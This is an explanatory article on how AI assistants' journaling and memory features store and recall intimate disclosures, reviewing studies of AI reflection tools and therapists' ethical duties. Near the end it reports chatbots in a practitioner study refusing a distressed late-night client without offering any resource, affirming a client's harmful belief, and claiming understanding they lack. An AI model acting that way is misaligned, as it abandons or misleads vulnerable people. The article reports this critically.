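# How AI assistants should handle intimate disclosures in journaling and memory features

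## What happens to a private entry once an AI assistant receives it?

AI journaling is the practice of writing about one's own life to software in which a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text of its own, replies, asks questions or summarises. Some people do this in apps built for it. Others type the same things into general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which now have persistent memory, a feature that carries information from one conversation into later ones. Take an invented entry, typed late one evening:

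> "I stopped taking my antidepressant last week and haven't told Sam. We fought again and I slept in the spare room."

A month later, the same writer asks the same assistant for help with a cover letter, and a few days after that for advice about sleeping badly. Neither request mentions the entry. Whether the assistant draws on the entry in its answers depends on what the software has done with it since.

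The entry contains a fact about health, a secret, and one side of a quarrel with Sam. Sam is a third party, meaning a person in the entry who neither wrote it nor runs the service. The writer does not say who Sam is, though a reader will probably guess a partner. The writer also does not say why a doctor prescribed the antidepressant, and doctors prescribe antidepressants for anxiety and chronic pain as well as for depression. Any system that turns the entry into a note has to leave these details out or guess them.

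### Journals, assistants and companions

An AI journal is an app or assistant in which a person writes for reflection and a language model responds. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of tools that help people track, examine or regulate their emotions, and classed 13 of the tools as journaling support. One, Augmentiary, writes an interpretation of the entry and links it to earlier ones. Another, FutureLetter, suggests a sentence or a question when the writer stalls. A few require almost no writing. AutoJournaling, for example, summarises a continuous stream of smartphone screenshots and infers the person's feelings from them. These are research tools, and 38 of the 45 papers date from 2025 or the first half of 2026. The counts don't measure what people use at home. OpenAI's GPT models powered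 29 of the 45 tools, and commercial apps probably also rely on other companies' models. When a journal uses another company's hosted model, each entry goes to that company as well as to the journal's maker.

Companion apps give the user a character to talk to as a friend or partner. Liu and colleagues found only two studies of "emotional AI companions", one on Replika, so little of the research on reflective tools covers these apps. Users do at least expect companion apps to remember personal things, since that is much of their appeal.

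General assistants are a harder case because they weren't designed mainly as diaries. The same account that receives the entry about Sam also receives spreadsheets, recipes and job applications. An assistant with one memory for all purposes has to work out which part of a person's life is relevant to each request, whereas a journal can treat everything it holds as private reflection.

### From the message to the stored note

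When a user sends an entry, the application gives it to the model along with the provider's instructions, the earlier part of the conversation, and any notes the system holds about the user. Engineers call this combined text the context. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, a guide from the law firm ZwillGen, stress that what someone tells a model almost never changes its parameters. An assistant can seem to know a user because the application supplies the history, or a summary of it, again with each new message. Without that text, the model would have no information from earlier messages.

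The model then generates a reply, and the service logs both the entry and the reply. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists generated text, chat summaries and "personalised insights" among the data the company collects. So if an assistant responds to the sample entry by saying that Sam sounds controlling, that remark is stored with the writer's own words, and a later summary may draw on either. By default Google keeps this activity for 18 months, and human reviewers read a subset of chats. OpenAI may also use chats to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on. This is separate from memory, because the entry may help train a future model but does not change the current one.

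Memory proper begins when the system takes something from a conversation and makes it available elsewhere. OpenAI has added the main ways of doing this to ChatGPT one after another. The first memory system, which Thurrott dates to April 2024, let users ask the chatbot to remember particular facts. A year later, ChatGPT could refer to all past chats. In June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a version that maintains a summary of the user in the background, a process the company calls "dreaming".

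OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of October 2026, describes a saved memory as a short note stored separately from the conversation it came from. The user can request one, or ChatGPT can write one unprompted where that behaviour is available. For the sample entry, the note might read "Stopped taking antidepressant; has not told Sam". Because the note is stored separately, deleting the chat does not necessarily delete it.

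The newer summary is a general picture of the user that the system keeps revising as conversations accumulate, rather than a fixed list of items. One reason for the revisions is to stay current, which OpenAI counts among its three aims for good memory, along with carrying useful context forward and following the user's preferences. Android Authority relays the company's own example, in which a note that someone is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that they went. This is an improvement for holidays, which end on a known date, but a lapse in medication has no such date. The system can correctly change "last week" to "last month" and still be wrong about the present, because the writer may have restarted the tablets three days later and never mentioned it.

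Summaries can also be wrong from the start. Loomba and Leong give the example of a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. The system wrongly infers that the user no longer has the allergy, and the error affects later recommendations unnoticed. A system could make the same kind of error with the sample entry, plausibly summarizing it as "has depression" or "marriage in trouble" when the writer said neither.

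The other mechanism is retrieval, in which the system searches past conversations when a new request arrives. A common method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage, so that passages about similar things have similar lists. The software converts the new message into an embedding too and fetches the stored text with the closest embeddings, even if it shares no keywords with the message. A question about bad sleep is fairly close to an entry about a night in the spare room, while a request about a cover letter probably is not. This test is crude because it measures how closely two texts are related in meaning, not whether the writer would want them connected.

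OpenAI does not publish the test that ChatGPT applies. It says ChatGPT searches a user's history only when context is likely to improve the answer. The material can include files and, on some plans, connected apps such as Gmail, so a diary uploaded as a document could reach memory even if the user disclosed nothing in the chat. A list of sources may appear under a reply that used personal context, but the list may be incomplete. The memory summary in the user's settings, which OpenAI describes as a high-level view, may also be incomplete. Users who find no mention of their antidepressant in the summary therefore cannot conclude that ChatGPT no longer has that information.

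A temporary chat creates no memories, so it is the obvious place for an entry like this one if the writer thinks of it beforehand. Even in a temporary chat, or with memory switched off, OpenAI may still make limited use of earlier context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, which it keeps separate from personalisation.

### How Claude and Gemini differ

The three large assistants have become more similar. All of them now store information beyond the chat log and let users inspect it, but they still differ in how they handle health information. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* sets out the rules for Claude, and Google's notice does the same for Gemini.

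| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system keeps besides the chat | A summary it revises continually, or a list of saved memories | Separate topics, which it writes during the chat | Insights from past chats, with an editable summary |
| Health details the writer has shared | Can enter memory | Stay out of memory unless the writer opts in | Can shape later replies while Memory is on |
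| Where the writer can read the memory | A summary that may omit things | A list of topics in settings | A summary, for eligible users |
| Chat that adds nothing to memory | Temporary chat | Incognito chat | Temporary chat |
| Documentation | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |

Claude's memory design has changed quickly enough that older descriptions mislead. In September 2025, the software developer Simon Willison found that Claude kept no profile of the user. Instead, it searched past chats, and the user could see each search happen. A later version rebuilt a summary every 24 hours and supplied it to every new conversation outside a project, even one about a cover letter. Some Enterprise customers still have that version. The present system saves individual topics during the conversation. Bonifacic (2026), in *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions*, reported its arrival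 on 25 August 2026.

By default, the new system does not store information about health, religion, politics, gender identity and similar topics. The first time Claude declines to save something for this reason, the user sees a notice with an option to turn such storage on. The writer of the sample entry could see it minutes after the admission about the antidepressant, which is a poor time to choose a lasting setting. If the writer turns storage on, another notice appears each time Claude saves something sensitive.

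The filter might drop the first half of the sample entry and keep the second, because a quarrel with Sam is not clearly health or any other named category, and Anthropic lists "the people and places in your work and life" among the things Claude does remember. The filter also doesn't remove anything from the chat log. On paid plans Claude can search past chats, and Anthropic describes limits for incognito chats and projects but none by subject, so Claude could still find the whole entry. The user would at least see the search in the conversation.

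Google is more permissive. Under its notice, Gemini can use sensitive details from a user's earlier chats to tailor its answers if the Memory setting is on. Google turned the setting on by default when it introduced the use of past chats in August 2025 (9to5Google, 2025). It partly limits how Gemini uses sensitive data in its answers. When it launched Personal Intelligence, the feature that links Gemini to a person's email, photos and searches, Google said that it would avoid "proactive assumptions" about sensitive data such as health but would discuss the data if asked (9to5Google, 2026). That leaves open whether the writer's question about sleep also counts as asking about the antidepressant.

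Since November 2026, Gemini has also had a memory summary that users can edit. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) lists its headings as background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. Sam would fit naturally in it. The summary is officially for adult subscribers in the United States, though Keverenge found it working on a free account abroad.

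A person about to write something private might well turn off Gemini's Personal Intelligence for that chat and wrongly assume that the chat can't shape later ones. The setting only stops old information from shaping the current chat, according to a Google help page from early 2026.

### Why people tell machines what they keep from others

The writer told the assistant something that Sam does not know. Psychologists call sharing personal facts or feelings self-disclosure. Two experiments from before the era of language models still shape the discussion of why people confide in machines.

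Youngme Moon's *Intimate Exchanges* (2000) tested whether people reciprocate a computer's disclosures as they would another person's. Participants answered personal questions on a screen. For some of them, the computer stated a fact about itself, such as that users seldom needed its full speed, before asking about something like their greatest disappointment. These participants gave more intimate answers than the others, even though they knew they were typing to a machine.

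In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues studied fear of judgment by having participants talk to an animated interviewer on a screen. Some participants believed that software controlled the interviewer, and others believed that a person was operating it remotely. Those who believed it was software reported less fear of disclosing, did less to manage the impression they made, and showed more sadness. These differences came from what participants believed, since the researchers separately varied whether a person was actually operating the interviewer.

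Moon's participants opened up because the machine behaved a little like a conversation partner, while Lucas's did so because they thought no one was listening. Current assistants combine both conditions, since they answer warmly and are still only software. But neither experiment involved a machine that might bring up a participant's answer a month later, and the comfort of having no listener depends on what people assume will happen to their words.

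Many users are unsure what happens to a private entry. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews, conducted in Chinese, with 18 people about the memory of AI assistants, mainly ChatGPT's. Some thought memory lasted only as long as the chat window. Others thought their conversations went straight into the model's training and might surface for strangers. Several said they did not know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature. Some participants also wanted to be remembered. One wanted an assistant that served as a confidant to "remember what was confided", and another spoke of the closeness of being with someone who knows you. Interviews with 18 mostly young, well-educated volunteers cannot show how common each view is, but they do show that users don't all expect the same thing. One person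 might type the sample entry expecting it to be gone by the next day, while another would be disappointed if it were.

### The choices the entry leaves open

The assistant first has to reply, although the entry contains no question. It could respond to the medication, the secrecy, the fight or the night in the spare room, or ask which of these the writer wants to talk about. Each option emphasizes a part of the entry that the writer may not have meant to stress.

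The system could then store the whole entry as a note, store only that the writer has someone called Sam in their life, or store nothing and rely on the log. Keeping a fact and bringing it up are separate decisions. In ChatGPT, for example, a user can select "Don't mention this again", which reduces references to a fact but leaves its source in place.

Recall, the use of a stored fact in a later reply, is the choice that the writer will notice. If the writer asks for help with a cover letter, nothing in the entry would improve it. If the writer asks about poor sleep, the entry is relevant because stopping an antidepressant suddenly can disturb sleep, and an assistant that ignores the entry may give worse advice. The assistant could mention the entry directly, but the writer may have forgotten it or may have Sam in the room. It could ask whether any medication has changed lately. Or it could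 put recent medication changes at the top of a general list of causes, so that the writer would benefit from the stored fact but see no sign that the assistant used it.

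## Does writing to an AI help more than writing alone?

If the writer of the sample entry had put the same two sentences in a notebook, nothing would have replied, and no system would have stored a note about Sam. The case for an AI journal therefore depends largely on whether the reply does some good that writing alone would not.

### What writing does without a reply

Psychologists have studied this kind of private writing, now called expressive writing, since 1986, when James Pennebaker and Sandra Beall published the first experiment on it. Participants write for 15 to 20 minutes a day, usually on three or four consecutive days, about their "deepest thoughts and feelings" on an upsetting experience. They ignore spelling and grammar. A control group writes for the same time about something trivial. According to *Changes in language use mediate expressive writing's benefits*, researchers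 tell both groups that their texts will stay confidential, and they don't reply to what participants write.

An early meta-analysis by Joshua Smyth made the method look quite powerful. It pooled 13 of these experiments and found an average effect of d = 0.47, according to *The Utility of Verbal Therapy for Pediatric Cancer Patients and Survivors*. The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, a standard unit for how widely scores spread. With a d of 0.47, the average person who wrote about an upsetting experience ends up better off than about 68% of the control group, compared with 50% if the writing had no effect.

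Later estimates are lower. In 2006 Joanne Frattaroli pooled 146 studies and found an average effect equivalent to a d of about 0.15, meaning the average writer did better than only 56% of the control group. Some reviews find no effect. *Chasing elusive expressive writing effects* counts three meta-analyses that support a benefit and three that don't. Results for people writing about illness are also mixed. *Effect of Expressive Writing Intervention on Health Outcomes in Breast Cancer Patients* pooled 11 trials and found no significant change in mood, depression or anxiety.

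Writing alone probably helps a little on average, and some people much more than others. This makes it hard to test whether writing to an AI helps more. If the AI's reply doubled the average benefit, a trial would need roughly 700 people in each group to detect the difference reliably, far more than any study in this section had.

The expressive-writing results are also hard to apply to the sample entry. It is 21 words long and presumably took under a minute to type, whereas participants usually wrote for 45 to 80 minutes in total. An AI might help simply by keeping someone writing for longer.

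Putting an experience into words may help in itself. *The Health Benefits of Autobiographical Writing* describes an experiment by Sonja Lyubomirsky and colleagues, who randomly assigned students either to write about the worst experience of their lives or only to think about it for the same length of time. Four weeks later, the students who wrote reported better mental health and higher life satisfaction than those who only thought. Someone typing to an assistant also puts the experience into words, so they may get this benefit whatever the assistant replies.

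### MindScape

Nepal, Pillai and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known study of an AI journal, *MindScape Study*, at Dartmouth College. They gave 20 students an Android app for eight weeks and paid them up to $130. Eleven of the students already kept a journal. The researchers turned away applicants with high depression scores because nobody would be monitoring the prompts as they were sent.

MindScape collected data from each student's phone about sleep, movement, calls, screen time and the length of face-to-face conversations. It used a campus map to tell the gym from the library. The app summarised these data, removed identifying details and sent them to OpenAI's GPT-4, which wrote a question for that evening. A student whose sleep had changed might be asked whether this was affecting their energy. If the student had just reported a low mood, GPT-4's instructions were to steer towards gratitude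 or self-compassion.

The app sent a notification two hours before the student's usual bedtime. The student rated the day, did a one-minute breathing exercise, saw the question and then wrote or recorded an entry. Four times a day, the app also sent a short remark about what the student seemed to have been doing, which the student could rate with a thumbs up or down.

To protect privacy, the researchers did not let GPT-4 use the journal entries to write its questions. GPT-4 also did not reply to the entries. MindScape therefore tests whether an AI can ask a good opening question, a much narrower issue than whether it should respond to a confession about medication.

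The students filled in the same questionnaires before and after six weeks of personalised questions, and several scores improved. Positive mood rose by 7%, from 31.5 to 33.7 on a scale from 10 to 50. Negative mood fell by 11%, and loneliness by 6%. The students also completed a weekly survey that included the PHQ-4, a four-question screen for anxiety and depression scored from 0 to 12. Their PHQ-4 scores fell by an average of 0.25 points a week, or about 1.5 points over the six weeks.

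These results are weaker than they look. Nepal and colleagues count a result as significant if a change that large would turn up by chance less than 10% of the time. Most psychologists use 5%, and the changes in positive mood and loneliness don't meet that standard. Five of the 24 measures in the before-and-after comparison do, but one of those changes was a 13% drop in students' ratings of their relationships with other people. The weekly surveys showed no reliable change in positive or negative mood. About 15 students answered them in a typical week of the main phase, but only six did in week seven and three in week eight.

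A larger problem is that MindScape had no control group. Students' moods follow the academic calendar, and the researchers acknowledge that exams or breaks could explain the improvement. The breathing exercise or the nightly habit of writing, with any prompt or none, might also have helped. Some students may have signed up during a low period that would have passed anyway. The study can't separate these explanations from the effect of the AI.

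In the last two weeks, everyone got the same generic question about what was on their mind. This phase is a poor comparison because it always came second, when the novelty had worn off, and the before-and-after questionnaires did not cover it. The group wrote about 89 entries a week with the personalised questions and 64 with the generic one, and entries were around 44 words long in both phases.

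The students' comments were mixed. Seventeen of the 20 said the personalised questions made them reflect more deeply than usual at least some of the time. One student found it easier to decide what to write about with a prompt but added, "I don't know if I access my feelings in the same way". A question about last night's sleep could lead the writer of the sample entry to mention the spare room, or equally to write 44 words about sleep hygiene without mentioning Sam.

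### What users say about tools that respond

Other research tools do read what people write. Taewan Kim and colleagues built MindfulDiary (2024), in which psychiatric patients kept a journal for four weeks by talking to GPT-4, which asked questions based on what they had said. *ExploreSelf* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that these questions helped patients explore past experiences and emotions. It also describes a drawback of the chat format. People have to answer the last message, so the model's choice of question largely determines what they reflect on.

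ExploreSelf, their own tool, is designed to avoid this. The user writes an opening account of a problem, and the software suggests themes to explore. Under each theme it offers several questions, with optional keywords and comments for anyone who gets stuck. The user can ignore all of these or add a theme of their own. With the sample entry, the tool might suggest the medication and the argument as separate themes and let the user choose.

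Nineteen people each used ExploreSelf once, for 30 to 60 minutes. Afterwards they reported a greater sense of control than before, and they said they liked being able to choose. Since everyone used the same tool, the study doesn't show whether they would have felt the same after writing on a blank page. It also doesn't show whether the feeling lasted until the next day.

Many papers in this field have similar limits. Liu and colleagues (October 2026) included only papers that had tested a tool with users in their review, and excluded 14 of the 93 they read in full for lacking such a test. Participants in the remaining studies were mostly young, educated and connected to a university. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, written for a 2027 conference, Nepal, Soh and colleagues describe most studies of AI reflection tools as short and small, with no comparison group.

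*Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot* (2026) describes a pilot at a Swiss university that lost most of its participants. Counsellors offered a chatbot to 100 students. Forty-two completed the first survey, 20 used the chatbot enough for analysis, and six completed the final survey. The researchers had randomly given some students two weeks of access and others four, but too few took part to compare the two groups.

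The Safespace pilot is more useful for showing when people write. Students used it most late at night and early in the morning, when friends and counsellors are hard to reach. Students with more symptoms of depression opened up emotionally in 99% of their sessions, compared with 84% for the others, although that group had only eight students. The sample entry, typed late in the evening by someone who has been taking an antidepressant, would not have been unusual in the pilot.

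### A trial with a proper comparison

Serena Soh and three colleagues ran the kind of trial that the field mostly lacks, and their paper is in press at *Technology, Mind, and Behavior*. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, which all four also worked on, gives the design and results described here.

In the trial, Soh's team asked young adults to think about their careers on four days. On the first day they chose a career goal, and on the second they picked an obstacle and a strategy for dealing with it. On the third they turned the strategy into three steps with dates. On the fourth they imagined their future selves and the people who would support them. The team randomly assigned each person either to discuss these things with an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, or to answer nearly identical questions in an online form. The form accepted any answer, and each day it ended with a prompt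 to summarise their main themes.

Participants answered questionnaires before and after the programme and again a month later. They also filled in a short daily survey, starting four days before the first activity, so the researchers had a baseline for each person.

The team ran the trial twice. The first run, in May and June 2025, had 165 students from universities and community colleges. Some of them found the agent repetitive, so the team rewrote its instructions. For the second run, that autumn, the team recruited 277 people from across the United States to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and 224 of them finished. In this run, people who talked to the agent wrote about 1,430 words each and those who used the form about 1,440, so any difference between the groups is unlikely to come from one group writing more.

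The daily surveys suggested that the programme helped in both formats. But in the national sample, the people who had talked to the agent came out less settled than the people who had filled in the form. (The differences in the student sample were not statistically significant.)

| Outcome in the national sample | Agent compared with form (standardised coefficient) |
|---|---|
| Examining one's current plan in depth | −0.08 |
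| Sense of purpose and meaning in life | −0.08 |
| Feeling that the plan is one's own | −0.07 |
| Having committed to a career | −0.07 |
| Having made a commitment, on a second scale | −0.05 |
| Doubt about one's career | +0.04 |
| Flexibility about one's career | +0.06 |
| Exploring a range of careers, one month later | +0.13 |

Positive mood rose during the programme in both groups, but it rose less from day to day among those who talked to the agent.

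A standardised coefficient expresses a difference in standard deviations, so that researchers can compare questionnaires with different scales. The coefficients here are small. A coefficient of −0.08 means a gap of 0.08 standard deviations if the researchers standardised only the outcome, and about 0.16 if they also standardised group membership. Either way, the average person in the agent group would rank between the 44th and 47th percentile of the form group, a difference too small to notice in a friend. With so many outcomes, one or two of the differences could also be due to chance, and the team had not registered career doubt as an outcome in advance. Nearly a fifth of the national sample dropped out, which can distort the comparison if different sorts of people left each group.

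Even so, most of the results lean against what earlier studies suggested. In this trial, conversation produced no clear gain over a form that costs almost nothing to run, although users of AI reflection tools tend to say that conversation deepens their thinking. People may well enjoy an exchange and feel that they are making progress without ending up better off than if they had written alone, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that the AI is helping.

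Soh's team suggests that people who write alone feel more ownership of their conclusions than people who answer to someone, even software, but the trial did not test this explanation. When Nepal and colleagues reviewed the transcripts, they found that participants whom the agent pressed more often for a decision reported more doubt at the end, though the agent may have pressed indecisive people more.

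### From careers to illness and love

This result may not apply directly to the sample entry, which is a private confession rather than part of a career programme.

The first difference is the goal. Soh's programme existed to help people explore and commit to a career, so less commitment looks like a worse result in the trial, but it could be a better one in journaling. An assistant shouldn't make the writer more committed to having stopped an antidepressant without telling anyone, and a conversation that left them less sure about that might have done some good. A firm conclusion about the fight with Sam, reached late at night, is probably also worse than none.

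Careers also involve less shame than mental illness or a failing relationship. In an experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, people disclosed more readily when they believed that no human was listening. This may be why someone would tell an assistant about the antidepressant before telling Sam. But the experiment compared software with a human listener, and a notebook has no human listener either, so the finding does little to show that writing to an AI helps more than writing alone.

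When an entry concerns health, an AI could have one clear advantage over a notebook, because it can supply medical information the writer lacks. For example, some people who stop an antidepressant suddenly get withdrawal symptoms, including dizziness, irritability and poor sleep. A writer who doesn't know this might attribute all of them to the fight, and an AI could point out the possible connection. This help is closer to good medical information than to reflection, so neither a trial about career goals nor expressive-writing studies would measure its value.

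The trial's agent was also much more directive than a typical journal. It followed a script that required a daily decision from people who had signed up to make plans. The writer of the sample entry did not ask for a plan or anything else. An assistant that replied briefly and let the writer continue might avoid whatever went wrong in the trial, although no one has shown this. Models newer than GPT-4o may also hold better conversations, but they would not necessarily prevent the possible loss of ownership, because it would come from having to respond to something at all.

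The trial still gives developers reason to be modest about how much replies help. It kept the questions and the amount of writing nearly constant, and adding a conversation brought no overall benefit. Developers who believe their assistant helps people through illness or heartbreak would need a similar trial on those subjects, with a comparison group that does the same writing but gets no reply. That trial should also last longer than four days, since people can come to expect a reply.

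The benefit also depends a lot on what the person would otherwise have done. Some people will never keep a notebook, and others abandon it because they don't know what to write. Nine of the 20 students in MindScape were not keeping a journal when they joined. For someone like that, the alternative to an AI journal is often no writing at all, so even the small average benefit of writing would be a gain. If the person would have written anyway, the AI's reply needs to add something beyond the benefit of writing, and so far the evidence gives little reason to make that reply long.

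## Which duties of a therapist apply to an AI that hears confidences?

A psychologist who heard about the antidepressant and the spare room would already have told the client who else might learn of them. The psychologist would also have relevant training, secure notes and a plan for the client if the practice closed. Professional codes require all of this. They don't bind an AI assistant, which belongs to no profession, but the reasons for their rules can still apply to it.

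Most US discussions of chatbots and therapy start from the American Psychological Association's (APA) *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017). It combines broad principles for psychologists to aspire to with specific standards the association can enforce. A draft revision (APA, 2024) has a separate section on technology, and a task force was still presenting the draft at the association's convention in August 2026.

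Complaints under these standards can go to the APA's ethics committee or to other bodies that have adopted the standards. Australia ties its code more closely to the right to practise. The Psychology Board of Australia, which registers psychologists, introduced its own code on 1 December 2025. The council that assesses psychologists' conduct in New South Wales now applies that code, according to the Health Professional Councils Authority's *The new Code of conduct for psychologists* (2026).

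An AI assistant has no professional registration to lose if it breaches a duty, as a therapist does, so any duty that carries over has to fall on the company that runs it. Someone outside the company has to be able to enforce that duty, because otherwise compliance is voluntary.

### Consent and confidentiality

Under the APA code, psychologists must tell clients as early as feasible what therapy will involve, what it costs, which third parties have a role and where confidentiality ends. They must also give clients a chance to ask questions. Early notice matters because clients cannot take back what they have disclosed. A psychologist may disclose confidential information without consent if the law requires it, or if the law permits it for a purpose such as consulting a colleague, collecting a fee or protecting someone from harm.

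These reasons apply at least as strongly to an assistant. Clients usually know roughly what a therapist does with a secret, whereas the users Zhang and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether a chatbot's memory lasted beyond the chat window. A therapist can promise to keep a secret and then keep it, but a model writes replies in conversations that the company stores. Replying "this stays between us" to the sample entry would be a promise on behalf of a company whose staff may read a sample of chats.

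Users accept a company's privacy notice when they sign up, but someone who signed up for help with spreadsheets was not thinking about marriage or medication. The APA code is a better model because it requires psychologists to discuss confidentiality at the outset and again when circumstances change. For a general assistant, the equivalent moment is when a chat first turns intimate, although a warning straight after a confession would feel like a rebuke. In a journal, a short line above the text box could state who may read the entry and whether later chats can use it. The writer would see this before typing anything, and the reply could then deal with what they said.

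### Competence and other roles

Psychologists may work only within the limits of their training and experience, and they refer clients elsewhere when a case falls outside them. Clients need this protection because they can't easily judge a therapist's skill. A licence is indirect evidence of that skill, and testing could provide evidence of an AI's. Lawrence, Schneider and colleagues (2024) argue in *The opportunities and risks of large language models in mental health* that developers should assess a model's competence and maintain it. Maintaining competence is important for assistants because a company can replace the model behind a journal overnight.

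Competence also depends on the case. A current model may have extensive information about antidepressant withdrawal but lack the name and dose of the drug this writer took. An assistant can competently explain the risks of stopping suddenly and suggest asking a pharmacist or the prescriber what to do next, but it isn't competent to tell this writer that stopping was fine.

The APA's *Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots and Wellness Applications* (2025), written with a panel of 15 outside experts, advises people not to use chatbots or wellness apps in place of a qualified provider, but accepts them as a supplement to care. It reports no consensus that these tools can do what care requires, such as understand a person's history, read non-verbal cues and assess risk. It cites studies in which apps built for mental health reduced stress, loneliness or depression, but none of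 those studies tested general chatbots. Persistent memory has since slightly weakened the objection about history, although a memory file holds only what the writer chose to mention and the system saved.

The APA also considers some uses reasonable, including organising one's thoughts and preparing for an appointment, according to eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health*. Helping the writer draft a message to the prescriber would fit well with these uses.

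Therapists also limit the other roles they play in a client's life. A psychologist shouldn't be a client's employer or business partner if the second role could impair the psychologist's judgment or lead to exploitation. General assistants mix roles by design, but the APA code does not prohibit a second role that poses no such risk. Editing a cover letter poses none unless the assistant mentions an antidepressant the user told it about in confidence.

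The company's own interests are a more serious problem. Therapists also earn money from return visits, but the code requires them to end therapy when a client is clearly not benefiting. A company that sells subscriptions has no such obligation. OpenAI promises in *Our approach to the Model Spec* to optimise for users' benefit rather than for revenue or for time on its site that does them no good. This is the right commitment, but outsiders can't easily check it because they don't see what the company measures when it trains and tests its models.

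### Session notes and the ordinary record

Therapists keep records so that they can resume treatment where the last session ended, another professional can take over, and an insurer or complaints panel can review what they did. The APA's *Record Keeping Guidelines* (2007) let the level of detail depend on the purpose and setting, and a client may ask for a minimal record. Where the law sets no other period, the guidelines suggest keeping an adult's full record for seven years after the last session.

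Most of a therapist's reasons for keeping records don't apply to an AI journal, which has no insurer to satisfy and no successor to brief. Continuity and accountability still matter, since people can check a log to see what the assistant said if its advice did harm. There is therefore less reason to keep a full record in an AI journal than in therapy, yet the journal usually stores every word, while a therapist might reduce an hour's conversation to a paragraph.

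US health-privacy rules distinguish the ordinary clinical record from "psychotherapy notes", a distinction that developers could borrow. The ordinary record contains diagnoses, symptoms, medication, treatment plans, test results and session times. Psychotherapy notes contain a mental health professional's account or analysis of what someone said in a session, and they count as such only if the professional keeps them separate from the rest of the record.

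A clinic can generally share a client's ordinary record for treatment, payment and administration without asking each time. With some exceptions, it needs the client's written permission before anyone but the therapist who wrote the session notes can use them. An insurer can't make payment depend on that permission. The rules for session notes are stricter because other people rarely need the notes. For example, a second doctor has to know about an antidepressant to prescribe safely, but not about the client's sleeping arrangements at home. Clients would also probably say less if they expected many readers.

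A clinic would therefore split the sample entry. The lapse in medication would go into the ordinary record, while the secret, the fight and the spare room could all stay in the session notes. Claude's default filter might do nearly the reverse, keeping the mention of Sam and dropping the antidepressant.

Clinical records and an assistant's memory can reasonably separate sensitive information differently, because they are used differently. Other clinicians read a clinical record, and they need the drug history. An assistant's memory is used in the writer's other conversations, most of which are about work, travel or dinner. A developer who copied the clinical rules for what to keep separate would leave the writer's antidepressant in the part of memory the assistant can use when helping with a cover letter.

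The separation is worth copying in an AI journal, which could keep entries and the assistant's interpretations of them in a store that only the journal can search. A small general file could hold facts that the writer has approved for use elsewhere, such as an allergy. Using the journal store for anything else, including model training or human review, would require separate permission, and the company could not withhold the journal from people who refused. Similarly, Lawrence and colleagues want people in clinical care to keep their access to treatment if they decline to involve a language model.

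US rules give clients no general right to see their therapist's session notes, partly because the notes are the therapist's private working thoughts. Developers should not copy this rule. If an assistant has stored the idea that Sam is controlling, the writer should be able to find and delete it.

The separation also has to be real. Session notes lose their special status if a therapist files them with everything else, and a sealed journal would be pointless if the assistant's search tool could still reach the full chat log. Even a real separation would not bring legal protection, because US health-privacy rules generally don't cover consumer apps. Legal protection usually depends on who receives the information. In New Zealand, for example, the Psychologists Board's *Keeping Records of Psychological Services* (2026) explains that every registered psychologist counts as a health practitioner,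 so laws on health information apply to all of them, whatever their specialism. Those laws don't cover the same words typed into a journal just because the words are about health.

### When the service ends

Before ending therapy, psychologists normally discuss this with the client and suggest other providers where appropriate. They also plan for their own illness, retirement or death, including what will happen to the files. These rules protect people who have come to rely on someone and keep records from people who shouldn't see them.

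AI companies retire models more abruptly than therapists end treatment. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that on 29 January 2026 the company announced it would retire GPT-4o, a model that some users were strongly attached to, from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. Later that year it gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. When it retired GPT-5.1 in March, existing conversations continued automatically on a newer model. This is convenient for someone working on a spreadsheet, but for someone keeping a journal it is more like arriving at a session to find a new therapist who has already read the file.

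A company doesn't owe a closing session to everyone who has used its chatbot. But it can easily give reasonable notice, offer a readable copy of the entries and delete its own copy on request. The case for these steps is stronger if the company has encouraged people to confide in the chatbot.

### How practitioners judged chatbots

For *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) asked practitioners to compare chatbots with professional codes. From May 2023 to October 2024, seven peer counsellors instructed various models to act as therapists using cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people examine and change unhelpful thoughts. They then brought their own problems to the models in 110 sessions and discussed the results in weekly groups.

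The researchers also simulated 27 sessions from public transcripts of human peer counselling. They gave a model the conversation up to something the client had said and had it write the next reply. Three licensed psychologists evaluated the results. The researchers sorted the practitioners' criticisms into 15 kinds of violation.

Some of the models' failures concern ordinary conversational skill. The models wrote too much and offered solutions before asking questions, and one psychologist said sessions felt "more like a lecture". Other failures are more serious. When a client believed her father wished she had never been born, the model accepted the belief and built on it. A user from the Global South was upset about breaking family rules, and the model gave advice about independence and self-worth that ignored the family's values.

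In another simulated session, a client wrote at 3:30 in the morning about feeling lonely and depressed. The model apologised, said it could not help and recommended talking to a professional or someone trusted, but gave no number to call. A psychologist called this abandonment and pointed out that the client had just described rejection.

The practitioners also objected to phrases like "I understand", which the study calls deceptive empathy because the model has no self that could understand. A better model could stop lecturing, but better replies would not resolve this objection because, unlike the others, it is about what the model is.

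The study is good at identifying what can go wrong, but it reports no rate for any of the violations and didn't evaluate the human counsellors' own replies in the same way. The clients in the simulated sessions couldn't react to the model, because their words came from a conversation with someone else. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, are several generations old and had instructions to provide therapy. An assistant that receives the sample entry has no such instructions, so it may lecture less but also be less prepared for a crisis.

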